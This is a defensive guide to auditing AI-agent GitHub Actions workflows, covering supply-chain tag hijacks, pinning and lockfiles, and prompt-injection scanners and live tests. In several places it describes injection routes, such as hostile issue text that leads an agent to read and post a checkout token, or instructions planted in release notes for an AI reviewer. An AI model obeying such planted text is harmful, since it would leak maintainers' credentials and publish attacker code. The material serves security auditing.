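Many projects used the action `tj-actions/changed-files` to find which files a pull request or commit had changed. On March 14 and 15, 2025, an attacker pointed its v1 through v45.0.7 tags at a single malicious commit, according to the vulnerability record from GCVE (2025). The new code searched the runner software's memory for secrets and printed them in the workflow's log, according to the copy of the advisory on ecosyste.ms. Anyone could read those logs if the repository was public. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets.

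The compromise affected more than 23,000 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), a contributed article that promotes a webinar by the security company Chainguard. That figure doesn't show how many leaked a secret. Projects that had already pinned the action to a hash kept running the old code.

According to Houwing, the attacker probably got in through another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, whose compromise most likely exposed the access token of the tj-actions bot. Security Affairs reports that the malicious commit carried the name of Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates. Git lets people enter any author name, so a familiar name on a commit is not evidence of where it came from.

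An AI reviewer could easily use an action like this to choose which files to send to the model, and run it in the same job that holds the model's API key.

### Rewritten tags in 2026

A year later, attackers moved the tags of `aquasecurity/trivy-action`, which runs the vulnerability scanner Trivy. According to *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026), they had stolen a service account's token in February 2026 through a `pull_request_target` workflow that checked out an outsider's code. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, did not fully replace its credentials afterwards. BoostSecurity's preliminary account, *20 Days Later*, calls it highly likely that the attackers used the same token again on March 19.

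Attackers moved 75 of trivy-action's 76 version tags, according to Snyk and to Coopersmith's *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added* (2026). CraftedSignal's *Compromised trivy-action GitHub Action Leads to Credential Theft* (2026) gives the count as 76 of 77. The malicious code stole secrets and then ran the real scan, so affected workflows appeared normal. The exposure lasted about 12 hours, according to VPN Central's *Hackers hijacked Trivy GitHub Actions to steal CI/CD secrets*, which cites Aqua.

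The attack spread to actions for KICS, a Checkmarx scanner, and to LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models. Trent reports an estimate of hundreds of thousands of exposed credentials and the arrest of two people in August.

Attackers compromised more actions in May. *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) lists compromised actions among five separate attacks on May 18 and 19. That month, attackers also compromised `actions-cool/issues-helper` and stole credentials from workflows that ran it.

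Taking a compromised action offline stops the attack only while it stays offline. Zanki (2026), in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*, reported for the security company Socket that two compromised actions became available again in September with their malicious tags still in place. About 15,000 repositories depend on one of them, `issues-helper`, according to Antipov (2026), in *Отключённые GitHub Actions ожили с вредоносными тегами*. A project whose workflow still used the old tag could therefore start running malicious code again without anyone editing the file.

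### What a hash leaves moving

Pinning an action to a hash locks the files from one repository. Most agent actions also download other things while the job runs, and the auditor has to check each of them.

| What can still change | Where to look | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions called inside the pinned action | `uses` lines in its `action.yml` | A lockfile that covers nested actions |
| The agent client | Inputs such as `gemini_cli_version`, and install commands | An exact version |
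| Containers | `container` settings, `docker://` references, `FROM` lines | An image digest, which is a hash of the image |
| Packages and extensions | `npm install`, `pip install`, `gh extension install` | An exact version, with a checked hash if the tool supports it |
| MCP servers | The agent's MCP configuration | An exact version, if the server runs on the runner |
| The model | The model setting, or the action's default | A dated model name, if the provider offers one |

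A composite action can call a second action by tag. Pinning the composite action to a commit hash fixes the text of that call, but GitHub still looks up the tag on each run. The auditor should therefore read `action.yml` at the pinned commit.

The agent client matters more to an audit than the action around it, because the client controls which instruction files it loads and how it checks commands against the tool list. Google's action normally installs the latest Gemini CLI, so two runs of the same pinned action can use different client versions. Installing the latest version also exposes the job to unauthorized releases, such as the one published for Cline's command-line tool.

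Pinning an action does not necessarily pin the containers and programs it uses. A pinned action that uses Docker may still build its image during the run, with unpinned dependencies. During the Trivy attack, BoostSecurity found backdoored copies of Trivy 0.69.4 on GitHub Releases, the package manager Homebrew and Amazon's container registry. A project could therefore have pinned the action correctly and still installed the attackers' version of the scanner. Three days later, Socket reported new Trivy images numbered 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

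Even a check on pinned versions can include an unpinned download. *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026) gives an example job that verifies a project's locked actions with an extension to GitHub's command-line program. The job installs the extension by its tag, `v0.4.1`, and a lockfile for actions doesn't cover that download. The workflow gives its token no permissions, which limits what a hijacked extension could do there.

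Many MCP servers are npm packages that the agent's configuration starts with the command `npx`. On a fresh runner, a command with no version number fetches the newest release. If the server runs on somebody else's machine, its operator can change it at any time, and the project can't pin it. Such a change can affect the model as well as the tools, because the server's tool descriptions are part of the agent's context.

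### Model aliases

A model alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer model. In Claude Code, for example, `--model sonnet` selects a version of Sonnet that Anthropic chooses and updates. The model's behaviour can then change between two runs even if the workflow, the action and the client are identical.

Test results may no longer apply once an alias points to a different model. If the model refuses a hostile issue on Monday, the same alias may lead to a model that follows its instructions on Friday. A dated name, such as `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, makes it easier to tell which model a test covered. Pinning also keeps the project on an old model, which may be easier to attack than its successors, and the job will fail when the provider retires that model. If the job's safety depends partly on the model, maintainers should pin the version and repeat the tests before changing it.

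### A commit that exists only in a fork

GitHub lets a repository and its forks share stored code. If someone forks `actions/checkout` and pushes a commit to the fork, GitHub can find that commit under the original repository's name. A workflow that refers to `actions/checkout` with the commit's hash then runs the code from the fork, although the line appears to name GitHub's own action. According to Houwing, Chainguard demonstrated this in 2023 and called the result an impostor commit.

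In March 2026, the Trivy attackers used the way GitHub shares commits between forks to plant code that looked like it came from GitHub's checkout action, and they labelled it a security fix, The Hacker News reports. Khan's Cline demonstration relied on the same sharing to make a package appear to come from Cline's repository.

The attacker still has to get the hash into the workflow, for instance through a stolen credential or a pull request that a maintainer merges. A reviewer may well approve the change because it replaces a tag with a hash, which is what security guides recommend. In the attack on a related action, `setup-trivy`, the malicious commit used a real contributor's name and a message about pinning a checkout to a specific commit, according to the timeline on ramimac.me.

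To check a hash, the auditor can open the commit's page under the action's own repository, where GitHub displays a warning if the commit belongs to none of its branches. The same check works from the command line:

```shell
gh repo clone actions/checkout
cd checkout
git branch -r --contains 3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1
git rev-parse "v7.0.1^{commit}"
```

An ordinary clone leaves out commits that exist only in forks, so the third command fails for an impostor commit. If Git finds the commit but lists no branch, the commit is reachable only through a tag. Some projects publish releases that way, so this result needs a closer look but isn't proof of an attack. The last command prints the hash behind the version tag, which should match the hash in the workflow. A mismatch may mean that the comment is wrong or that someone has moved the tag since the project pinned the commit. These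 commands confirm where the code is, but somebody still has to review what it does.

### GitHub's controls

Since August 2025, administrators have been able to make workflows fail if they use an action without a full commit hash (GitHub, 2025). The policy checks only that the reference is a 40-character hash, so an impostor commit passes.

Once a maintainer publishes an immutable release, nobody can change its files or move its tag. Only the action's maintainers can turn this on, so a project can't apply it to actions it merely uses. Immutable releases also conflict with tags that are meant to move, such as `v8`. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* explains that the maintainers of `setup-uv`, an action that installs a Python tool, stopped publishing short tags, so users now have to write out a full version such as `v8.1.0`.

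The newest control is a lockfile, a file that records the exact commit behind each action. GitHub (2026) made lockfiles generally available on October 28, two weeks after the public preview began. A command-line extension writes the file to `.github/workflows/actions.lock`. This shortened entry comes from van Kemenade's example:

```yaml
workflows:
  '.github/workflows/lint.yml':
    - 'actions/checkout@v7.0.1'
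dependencies:
  'actions/checkout@v7.0.1':
    ref: 'v7.0.1'
    commit: 'sha1-3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1'
```

The workflow keeps the readable tag, but GitHub runs the commit recorded in the lockfile even if the tag moves. The lockfile also records nested actions, which a hash in the workflow can't pin. In van Kemenade's project, the extension replaced the existing hashes with tags. An auditor who sees tags should therefore look for a lockfile before reporting the workflow as unpinned. An auditor could also wrongly report a workflow as pinned if a project copied it without its lockfile, because the copy has only the tags.

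GitHub's documentation left open what happens when the lockfile and the workflow disagree, so re_taro_ (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか*, tested it in a public repository:

- When the workflow used an action or version missing from its lockfile, the run ended before any job started.
- When the lockfile contained a commit from an unrelated repository, the job failed before its first step.
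- When the lockfile contained an older commit of the same action, the job ran that older code.
- When the lockfile didn't list the workflow at all, the job ran and followed the tag as before.

The third result means that someone who can edit the lockfile can return a job to a version with a known flaw, while the workflow still shows the newer tag. Maintainers should review changes to `actions.lock` as carefully as changes to workflows. The extension's `--verify` option caught both the older commit and the unlisted workflow. Administrators can also turn on the "Require lockfile" policy, and the auditor should check that it covers the repository.

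The test with an unrelated repository doesn't show what happens with an impostor commit, which GitHub can find under the action's name. The Hacker News says a locked commit must be on a branch of the source repository. According to re_taro_, GitHub's documentation requires the commit to be reachable from the recorded tag or branch. Both rules should exclude a commit that exists only in a fork. But under the second rule, maintainers could lock in a malicious commit if they create the lockfile while an attacker controls the tag. GitHub warns that locking an action doesn't establish that it is safe.

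Actions stored in the project's own repository need a separate check. A workflow can call one with a path beginning `./`, which uses the copy in the checked-out folder. If the job has checked out a contributor's branch, the contributor may have changed that copy. *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* (songmu, 2026) recommends the newer `$/` form, which takes the action from the calling workflow's commit and applies its lockfile correctly.

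Lockfiles don't cover what a container build or shell command downloads, and GitHub Enterprise Server doesn't support them yet.

### How many workflows pin their actions

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows in Java, C++ and Python projects. Of these, 6.3% pinned at least one action to a hash, 93.7% referenced at least one by tag and 12.6% referenced at least one by branch. A workflow can belong to several of these groups, so the share that pinned every action to a hash may be lower than 6.3%. Hashes were most common in Java projects, at 15.8%, and least common in Python projects, at 2.7%.

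*Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites earlier research in which fewer than 3% of repositories followed the advice to use hashes. Neither figure is specific to AI workflows, and both predate GitHub's lockfiles. Future studies will have to count lockfiles too, or they will classify protected workflows as unpinned.

### The cost of missing a security fix

The main objection to pinning is that a pinned job doesn't receive security fixes, which matters a great deal for agents. When Google fixed the Gemini CLI sandbox flaw, for example, projects that had pinned an older client stayed vulnerable until someone edited the workflow. Vendors have also sometimes patched agent actions without an advisory, so maintainers who rely on security alerts may never learn that they need to update.

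Using a tag instead of a hash helps less with missed fixes than it seems to, because only a branch or a moving tag like `v7` brings in fixes automatically. A tag like `v7.0.1` normally stays where it is, so the project misses the same fixes as it would with a hash, and an attacker can still move the tag. *Beyond the YAML File* also cites a finding that most workflows use outdated releases, typically at least seven months behind the latest. Hash pinning can't be the main reason, because so few projects use hashes.

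Maintainers can use a bot such as Dependabot or Renovate to propose each update as a pull request. Dependabot updates the lockfile in the same pull request. Its pull requests run with restricted permissions, which, as songmu points out, makes it harder for a malicious new version to read the project's secrets during testing. The restriction may also leave an AI job without its model key, in which case maintainers can't fully test the update before merging it.

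Somebody has to review Dependabot's pull requests, because merging them automatically gives up much of the benefit of pinning. An AI reviewer is a poor substitute for a human one because the pull request descriptions can include the dependency's release notes, where an attacker who controls the dependency can plant instructions for the reviewing model.

A waiting period gives other people time to discover a malicious release. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, which is longer than the roughly 12 hours the attackers controlled the Trivy action's tags. The wait wouldn't have helped a project that followed those tags directly, because a moved tag takes effect on the next run.

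The wait also delays genuine fixes. Dependabot can propose a security update sooner when there is an advisory, but it can't recognize a fix that the vendor didn't announce. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports disagreement over whether delays are the right defence. A signature can help show who published a release, which a delay can't. But the Trivy attackers controlled one of Aqua's own service accounts, so a signature made with that account's credentials might have looked genuine.

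Maintainers can also subscribe to a vendor's releases on GitHub to learn of new versions even without an advisory. They then have to read the notes, and sometimes the code, to work out whether a vague entry describes a security fix. For a client that changes every few days, this takes a lot of time.

For an agent in a job with valuable credentials, the best arrangement is to pin both the action and the client, let a bot propose updates, and make one person responsible for watching the vendor's releases and skipping the usual waiting period when a fix is urgent. If nobody will do that work, following the vendor's major-version tag may be safer than staying on an old client with known flaws, especially if the same company already supplies the model. The argument for following the tag is much weaker for a small third-party action in the same job. An action that lists changed files, for example,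 rarely needs an urgent fix, so the project loses little by pinning it.

The auditor should record the age of each pinned version and who is responsible for updating it, because an agent client with a known flaw is a problem even if the workflow pins it correctly.

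## What do scanners and live tests find and miss?

Scanners can check thousands of workflow files in minutes, but two popular ones have no rule for outside text in a model's prompt. Scanners built for prompt injection do better, though they read only the files and can't see what a job will find on its runner. An auditor can gather evidence in four main ways:

| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
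|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Match risky text in a workflow file | Text that reaches the prompt through a variable, a file or an earlier step |
| Data-flow analysis | Traces outside text from step to step | Actions and routes missing from its lists |
| A model with written audit instructions | Reads the files and judges them | Different things on different runs |
| Live test on a copy | Runs the workflow with a harmless attack | Attacks the tester didn't try |

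### Pattern rules

The simplest pattern rule is a text search:

```shell
grep -rnE 'prompt:.*github\.event' .github/workflows
```

A line-by-line text search finds an event field on the same line as `prompt:`. It misses fields that appear on later lines of the prompt or arrive through an environment variable. A rule that reads the YAML structure can handle line breaks, but it may still miss the variable.

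sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* was written for model-calling steps. It flags event fields placed directly in any of four prompt inputs, and it lists three affected actions. OpenAI's Codex Action, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's `ai-inference` are not among them, so an auditor should check a rule's list of actions before trusting a clean result.

### zizmor and CodeQL

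As of August 2026, neither GitHub's CodeQL nor zizmor, an open-source scanner for GitHub Actions, had a rule to flag outside text in a workflow's prompt. Both are still useful for the rest of the audit.

zizmor's *Audit Rules* cover risky triggers, excessive permissions, credentials that checkout leaves on disk, impostor commits, unpinned actions and caches in release workflows. zizmor also warns about caller checks that compare `github.actor` with a bot's name. That field can name the last account to act on a pull request instead of the one that opened it, so an outsider may be able to pass the check. zizmor's *Release Notes* up to version 1.29 add checks for unpinned tools and for packages installed in `run` steps, but none for prompts.

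zizmor can catch some Prompt-to-Script flaws anyway. Its stricter settings flag every expression that GitHub inserts into a script, including a model's answer, so they would flag GitHub's old template for summarizing issues. They would not flag a script that safely puts the answer in an environment variable and then applies whatever label it names.

zizmor can't see where GitHub stores a secret. If a job names an environment, zizmor assumes that the job's secrets belong to that environment, although they may be available to the whole repository.

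Old scanner versions can also misread newer workflow syntax. In September 2025, GitHub began supporting YAML anchors, which let a workflow reuse a block defined elsewhere in the file. According to Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026), zizmor could analyze files that use anchors only on a best-effort basis until Trail of Bits and the zizmor team improved it in 2026.

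GitHub's July 2026 announcement of CodeQL 2.26.0 describes a new prompt-injection query for JavaScript and TypeScript applications, not for CI/CD workflows. The query finds user-supplied values in a model's system prompt. The same release changed the GitHub Actions queries only in how they recognize runners and describe untrusted checkouts. In August, GitHub (2026) adjusted the Actions queries for cache poisoning, checkouts and external triggers, but not for prompts.

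A project can pass a default CodeQL scan without pinning its actions. GitHub (2025) moved the query for unpinned tags out of the default set because it raised too many imprecise alerts. To run it, an auditor has to select the `security-extended` set.

### How TaintAWI follows outside text

Wang and colleagues built a scanner called TaintAWI for their study of AI workflows. It uses taint analysis, which marks every value an outsider can influence as tainted, follows those values through the workflow, and reports any that reach a place where they could do harm. TaintAWI works from three lists:

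- **Sources** are event fields that outsiders can fill in, such as issue bodies, comments and branch names.
- **Sinks** are the places where tainted text can do harm. They include agents' prompts and later commands such as `gh issue edit`, `gh api` and `git push`.
- **Guards** are caller checks that can keep an outsider from starting the model.

Each action has its own names for its prompt inputs, outputs and caller checks. The researchers had a language model extract these from the actions' documentation and code. They then compared 100 of the model's records with their own reading, and 95.9% of the fields matched. They also checked the most widely used actions completely by hand.

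TaintAWI then turns each workflow into a graph. Each node is either a value, such as an environment variable, or a place where something runs, such as a step. Some edges show what can run next, and others show where a value can go. To draw these edges, TaintAWI follows outputs between steps and jobs, and reads the shell scripts and JavaScript inside the workflow.

This shortened workflow runs when someone opens an issue:

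```yaml
steps:
  - id: ask
    uses: actions/ai-inference@v1
    with:
      prompt: "Pick a label for: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}"
  - env:
      ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
      LABEL: ${{ steps.ask.outputs.response }}
    run: gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL"
```

TaintAWI would analyze it as follows:

1. The issue body is a source, so TaintAWI marks it as tainted.
2. The issue body flows into `prompt`, so the prompt is tainted too. If this action were an agent, TaintAWI would record a Prompt-to-Agent flow here.
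3. Because the prompt is tainted, TaintAWI marks the action's `response` as tainted.
4. The response flows into `LABEL` and then into `gh issue edit`, which is a sink. This is a Prompt-to-Script flow.
5. TaintAWI checks whether an outsider can cause the run. Anyone can open an issue and nothing checks the caller, so it reports the flow.

Ordinary taint analysis stops after step 2, because the model writes new text and no line of the workflow copies the issue body into the response. TaintAWI adds a rule for this. For any model call A, with a value u in its prompt and an output v:

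tainted(u) ⇒ tainted(v)

The rule is deliberately too broad. It assumes that an outsider who can influence the prompt can influence every output, even if the model would ignore the outsider's input. That suits an audit, which shouldn't rely on the model to refuse.

### What TaintAWI found, and how other scanners compared

The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It reported 519. The researchers read these and confirmed that 496 were exploitable. Of those, 343 were previously unknown. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, but the maintainers hadn't fixed them. The analysis took just over 12 minutes and used little more than one processor core on average, so computing demands are no reason to skip this kind of scan.

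The researchers ran four other scanners on the same workflows. Two of them, Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's set of rules for the OpenGrep search program, match patterns. Aikido describes the risky pattern as outside content inserted directly into a prompt. The other two, CodeQL and a research tool called Argus, trace data. Neither had rules for prompts, so the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of agents' prompt inputs.

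| Scanner | Workflows flagged | Confirmed cases found, of 496 | Share of the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 76% |
| OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 71% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 64% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 74% |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 100% |

The table may overstate TaintAWI's advantage. The 496 cases are its own confirmed reports, so it finds all of them by definition. The researchers also didn't give Argus or CodeQL the rule about model outputs, so neither could find a Prompt-to-Script flow. The other scanners found between two thirds and three quarters of the Prompt-to-Agent cases. A project that already uses CodeQL could gain a lot by adding a list of prompt inputs.

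To look for cases that TaintAWI had missed, the researchers checked 400 alerts it hadn't raised, 100 from each of the other four scanners. Thirteen were real, so most of the extra alerts were false alarms, at least for the outside attacker the study assumed. But there were many extra alerts. Prompt Injection Scanner alone raised about 2,000 outside the confirmed cases. If 13 in 400 of those were real, TaintAWI missed about 65 cases there. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't report which scanners found the 13, and it leaves out any flaw that all five scanners missed.

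### Which parts of TaintAWI matter

The researchers also switched off one part of TaintAWI at a time and counted how many of the 496 cases it still found:

| Part switched off | Workflows reported | Confirmed cases found | Prompt-to-Script cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | 496 | 419 |
| Rule about model outputs | 117 | 103 | 0 |
| Links between steps, jobs and workflows | 102 | 89 | 0 |
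| Reading of scripts | 462 | 442 | 372 |
| Guard check | 881 | 496 | 419 |

TaintAWI finds no Prompt-to-Script cases if either the output rule or the links are missing, because it needs the rule to carry the taint through the model and the links to carry it to the next step.

Switching off the guard check loses no confirmed cases but adds 362 reports about workflows that outsiders can't start. An auditor may still want to see those reports, because a maintainer can start such a workflow on an outsider's issue.

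### What TaintAWI's results leave out

TaintAWI's sources are event fields, so they don't include a CLAUDE.md file in a contributor's branch or an issue that an agent fetches by number. The researchers collected workflows by searching for `uses` lines, so their results don't cover workflows that start an agent only from a shell command. They also acknowledge that TaintAWI can miss flows through complex shell code or scripts in other files.

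A guard can be faulty. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that the researcher RyotaK found a way around the permission check in Anthropic's workflow. TaintAWI examines how the maintainers configured a check and doesn't test the action's code, so it would count a broken check as protection. An auditor therefore also has to compare the action's version with published advisories.

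Wang and colleagues also exclude sandbox escapes and cache poisoning, which can make a reported flaw far more serious than it looks in the workflow file. TaintAWI flagged the issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how both techniques could extend an attack on that workflow toward the published Codex package.

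### Audits by a model

With the Agentic Actions Auditor from Trail of Bits, Claude Code follows a written method for reading workflows. It finds the model-calling steps and records their prompts, tools, allowed users, triggers, environment variables and permissions. It then checks for nine patterns:

- an event field placed directly in the prompt
- an event field that reaches the prompt through an environment variable
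- a prompt that has the agent fetch an issue or pull request
- a `pull_request_target` workflow that checks out the contributor's code
- logs or manually entered text in the prompt
- permitted commands that can run other commands
- model output that a later step runs as code
- settings that switch off the sandbox or tool limits
- user lists that admit everyone

For each finding, Claude writes a numbered trace from the outsider's action to the possible harm, so a person can easily check the result. It marks the parts of the trace that happen only when the job runs. The method also lists excuses that the model should reject, such as the claim that a sandbox prevents any real damage.

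Trail of Bits says the tool covers only GitHub and reads files without running anything. It also follows references only one level deep, so a report with no findings is incomplete until someone has checked the references it logged as unresolved.

None of the nine patterns covers an instruction file that arrives through an ordinary `pull_request` workflow, an unpinned action or a shared cache. The severity rules rate text placed directly in a prompt as more serious than text that arrives through a variable, although the model receives the same words either way. Trail of Bits gives no detection rate for the tool, and because a model does the checking, two runs may give different results.

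The auditing model is also an agent that reads other people's text, so it too can be exposed to prompt injection. The method forbids running any fetched workflow code, but that rule is only an instruction in a prompt. Anyone auditing an unfamiliar repository should therefore run the tool without credentials that can change anything.

GitHub offers a more general model-based scanner. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), the scanner's findings cannot block a merge, and it does not run on pull requests from forks, so it won't check a workflow change that an outsider proposes. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) describes a version that scans the whole repository, so it could examine that change after a maintainer merges it.

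Some evidence suggests that a model can find workflow flaws that a conventional scan misses. *How Copilot Created & Red Agent Found a CI/CD Bug* (Nagli, 2026) reports that an autonomous agent run by the security company Wiz found a script injection flaw in a public repository of the data company Snowflake, five days after an AI-generated fix had introduced it. A Wiz researcher said that a GitHub Advanced Security scan had missed the flaw, according to *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). This is one success reported by the agent's maker, and the flaw did not involve a step that calls a model.

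### Why simulated attacks give wrong answers

A simulated attack takes fewer resources than a live one. The model receives a hostile issue and tries to run a command, and a test program returns an invented result. To check how well this predicts what happens on GitHub, Isbarov and colleagues compared three research simulators with GitInject's live runs on 69 attack channels, or specific routes for an attack. In the live runs, 14 attacks worked and 55 failed.

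| Simulator | Working attacks it detected, of 14 | Failed attacks it counted as successful, of 55 | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed 71.4% of the working attacks, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. Results from InjecAgent and ToolEmu still matched the live runs more often than AgentDojo's did, because most of the attacks failed. A program that always predicted failure would also match the live runs 79.7% of the time.

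The errors come from what the simulators leave out. In one attack, the model obeys the attacker's request to read the login setting that the checkout step left in `.git/config`. On a real runner, the command returns a working token. In the simulator, that file doesn't exist, so the command returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack even though the model obeyed.

A simulator can also count an attack as successful when GitHub or the client would block it. This happens when the simulator lacks the limits of the real system, such as a sandbox that hides environment variables from the agent's commands or a network rule that stops a connection to the attacker's server.

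The sizes of the errors are uncertain. With 14 working attacks, AgentDojo's true miss rate could plausibly be from 45% to 88%. The researchers also chose attacks that depend on the runner, which none of the three simulators was built to imitate, and they acknowledge that a simulator with realistic runner state would do better. Simulations can still help compare how readily different models follow hostile text, but they can't show whether a particular workflow would leak its token.

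### When a live test is worth the cost

An auditor can report an obvious problem without a live test. If strangers can start an agent that has an unrestricted shell and a publishing token, the maintainers should fix the job before anyone tests it. A test is worth the effort when whether a job is exposed depends on something the files don't show, such as whether the client loads a contributor's instruction file, whether the sandbox hides a credential, or whether a condition blocks runs from forks. Tests are also worth repeating after an update to the client or the runner.

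GitInject is open source and includes 19 workflow configurations. An auditor can also run a similar test by hand:

1. Create the copy in an account or organization used only for testing, with no shared secrets, self-hosted runners or trusted cloud accounts.
2. Fill it with fake secrets that are easy to recognize. Use a separate model key with a low spending limit, because the model call has to work.
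3. Recreate the real repository's Actions settings, including the token's default permissions and the approval rules. Copying the files doesn't copy these.
4. Send the hostile text from a second account that has no access to the copy.
5. Ask for something harmless, such as posting one of the fake secrets, and record what changed on GitHub.
6. Run an ordinary task too, to confirm that the job works when nobody attacks it.
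7. Delete the repository and revoke the model key.

A test uses the job's real `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but the token works only in the copy of the repository. Testing the original repository is much riskier. For example, Wiz's agent reached data in Snowflake's internal work-tracking system, Jira. Wiz was testing under Snowflake's disclosure program, but Snowflake still had to replace a credential and check its logs to see whether anyone else had got in.

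A test copy of a repository can behave differently from the original. Some workflows run only if `github.repository` matches the project's name, so the job never starts in a copy and the attack appears to fail. GitHub's default block on `pull_request_target` applies only to public repositories, so a private copy, though safer for the tester, may run a job that GitHub would block in the public original.

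If the attack fails, the auditor should check the log to see whether the job started and whether the hostile text reached the model. If the text did reach the model, either the model refused or something on the runner blocked the attack. To find out which, the auditor can put the same harmless request in the prompt of the workflow copy, as if the maintainers had written it. If the model now tries to post the fake secret and the sandbox stops it, the workflow has a protection that doesn't depend on the model. If the secret appears in a comment, only the model's refusal stopped the original attack.

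## How do the answers combine into a verdict on one workflow?

A workflow is exposed when the auditor's answers form a complete path from a stranger's text to something harmful. A single weak setting often doesn't create a complete path, so the auditor answers every question before looking for paths, then decides how serious each one is.

### The checklist

| Question | Where to look | Answer that signals exposure | First fix |
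|---|---|---|---|
| Which jobs call a model? | `uses` and `run` lines, the workflows they call, installed apps | A job the maintainers had forgotten | Delete it, or add it to the audit |
| Who can start the job? | `on`, user and bot lists, `if` conditions, Actions policies | Any GitHub user, or a schedule that collects strangers' text | Require write access, if the task allows it |
| What outside text does the model read? | The prompt, `env` blocks, prompt files, commands that fetch text | Anything a stranger wrote | Remove the fields the task doesn't need |
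| Whose instruction files does the agent load? | Checkout steps, the client's documentation, a run's log | Files from a contributor's branch | Run the agent on the project's own branch |
| What can the agent's tools do? | Tool lists, settings files, sandbox options | Run any command, or read secrets and publish text | Remove the tools the task doesn't need |
| Which credentials can the job reach? | `permissions`, `secrets.`, login steps, the repository's default, the runner | A token that can write, or a publishing secret | Set `permissions: {}` for the workflow and grant the rest job by job |
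| Does the job share a cache with a release? | Caching steps and options in both workflows | The job can save an entry that the release restores | Stop the release job from restoring caches |
| What acts on the model's answer? | The action's output names, later steps, posted comments | A script or a person relies on unchecked text | Compare the answer with a fixed list in the script |
| What if the model obeys the outsider? | The answers above, or a live test | Only the model's refusal prevents harm | Take away a tool or a credential |
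| Can the job's code change without a commit? | Versions of actions, clients, containers and packages | A branch, a tag with no lockfile, or "latest" | Pin to a full commit hash, or add a lockfile |

To fix the credentials problem, OWASP recommends an empty `permissions` block in every workflow. A job added later then starts with no access, and whoever adds it has to list each permission it needs.

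### The logic of exposure

The answers combine like this:

exposed to injection = reach **and** outside text **and** (harmful tool **or** trusted output)

"Reach" means that an outsider can start the job, or can leave text that the job will read when someone else starts it. "Trusted output" means that a script or a person acts on the model's answer without checking it. This includes a review that maintainers rely on, even if no script reads it.

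Maintainers can break the path by removing reach or outside text. Removing the agent's tools may not be enough, because a later script may still act on the agent's output. A triage job has to read strangers' issues, so its maintainers usually have to deal with both the tools and the output.

The workflow's credentials determine how much an attacker could gain once a path exists. The same malicious issue might let an attacker change a label in one project and publish a release in another. The model's resistance to prompt injection makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't remove the path.

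An unpinned dependency is a separate attack path, so the auditor reports it even if the answers to all the questions about prompts are reassuring. The formula also doesn't cover the model bill, since an attacker can run it up without a tool or a trusted output.

### An invented triage workflow

The following workflow is invented, but each of its faults has appeared in real workflows. It labels new issues, and every night it rechecks the newest issue in case the first run failed.

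```yaml
name: Invented issue triage
on:
  issues: { types: [opened] }
  schedule: [{ cron: "0 1 * * *" }]
permissions: { contents: write, issues: write }
jobs:
  triage:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - uses: actions/cache@v5
        with:
          path: node_modules
          key: npm-${{ hashFiles('package-lock.json') }}
      - id: model
        uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
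        with:
          github_token: ${{ github.token }}
          allowed_non_write_users: "*"
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
          prompt: |
            Choose a label for the issue "${{ github.event.issue.title }}".
            If the title is blank, use gh to read the newest open issue.
            Return JSON with the issue's number and the label.
          claude_args: >-
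            --allowedTools "Bash(*)"
            --json-schema '{"type":"object"}'
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          ANSWER: ${{ steps.model.outputs.structured_output }}
        run: |
          gh issue edit "$(jq -r .number <<< "$ANSWER")" \
            --add-label "$(jq -r .label <<< "$ANSWER")"
```

The project also has a release workflow, not shown here. It restores `node_modules` under the same cache key and holds a token for publishing to npm.

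| Question | Answer for this workflow |
|---|---|
| Which jobs call a model? | `triage` |
| Who can start the job? | Anyone who opens an issue; the schedule also starts it every night |
| What outside text does the model read? | The title, and at night whatever Claude fetches with `gh` |
| Whose instruction files does the agent load? | The project's own, because checkout uses the default branch |
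| What can the agent's tools do? | Run any shell command |
| Which credentials can the job reach? | A token that can change code and issues, which checkout also leaves on disk, and the Anthropic key |
| Does the job share a cache with a release? | Yes, and the nightly run can write to it |
| What acts on the model's answer? | A script that applies any label to any issue |
| What if the model obeys the outsider? | The outsider can change code and may reach a release |
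| Can the job's code change without a commit? | Yes, all three actions use tags |

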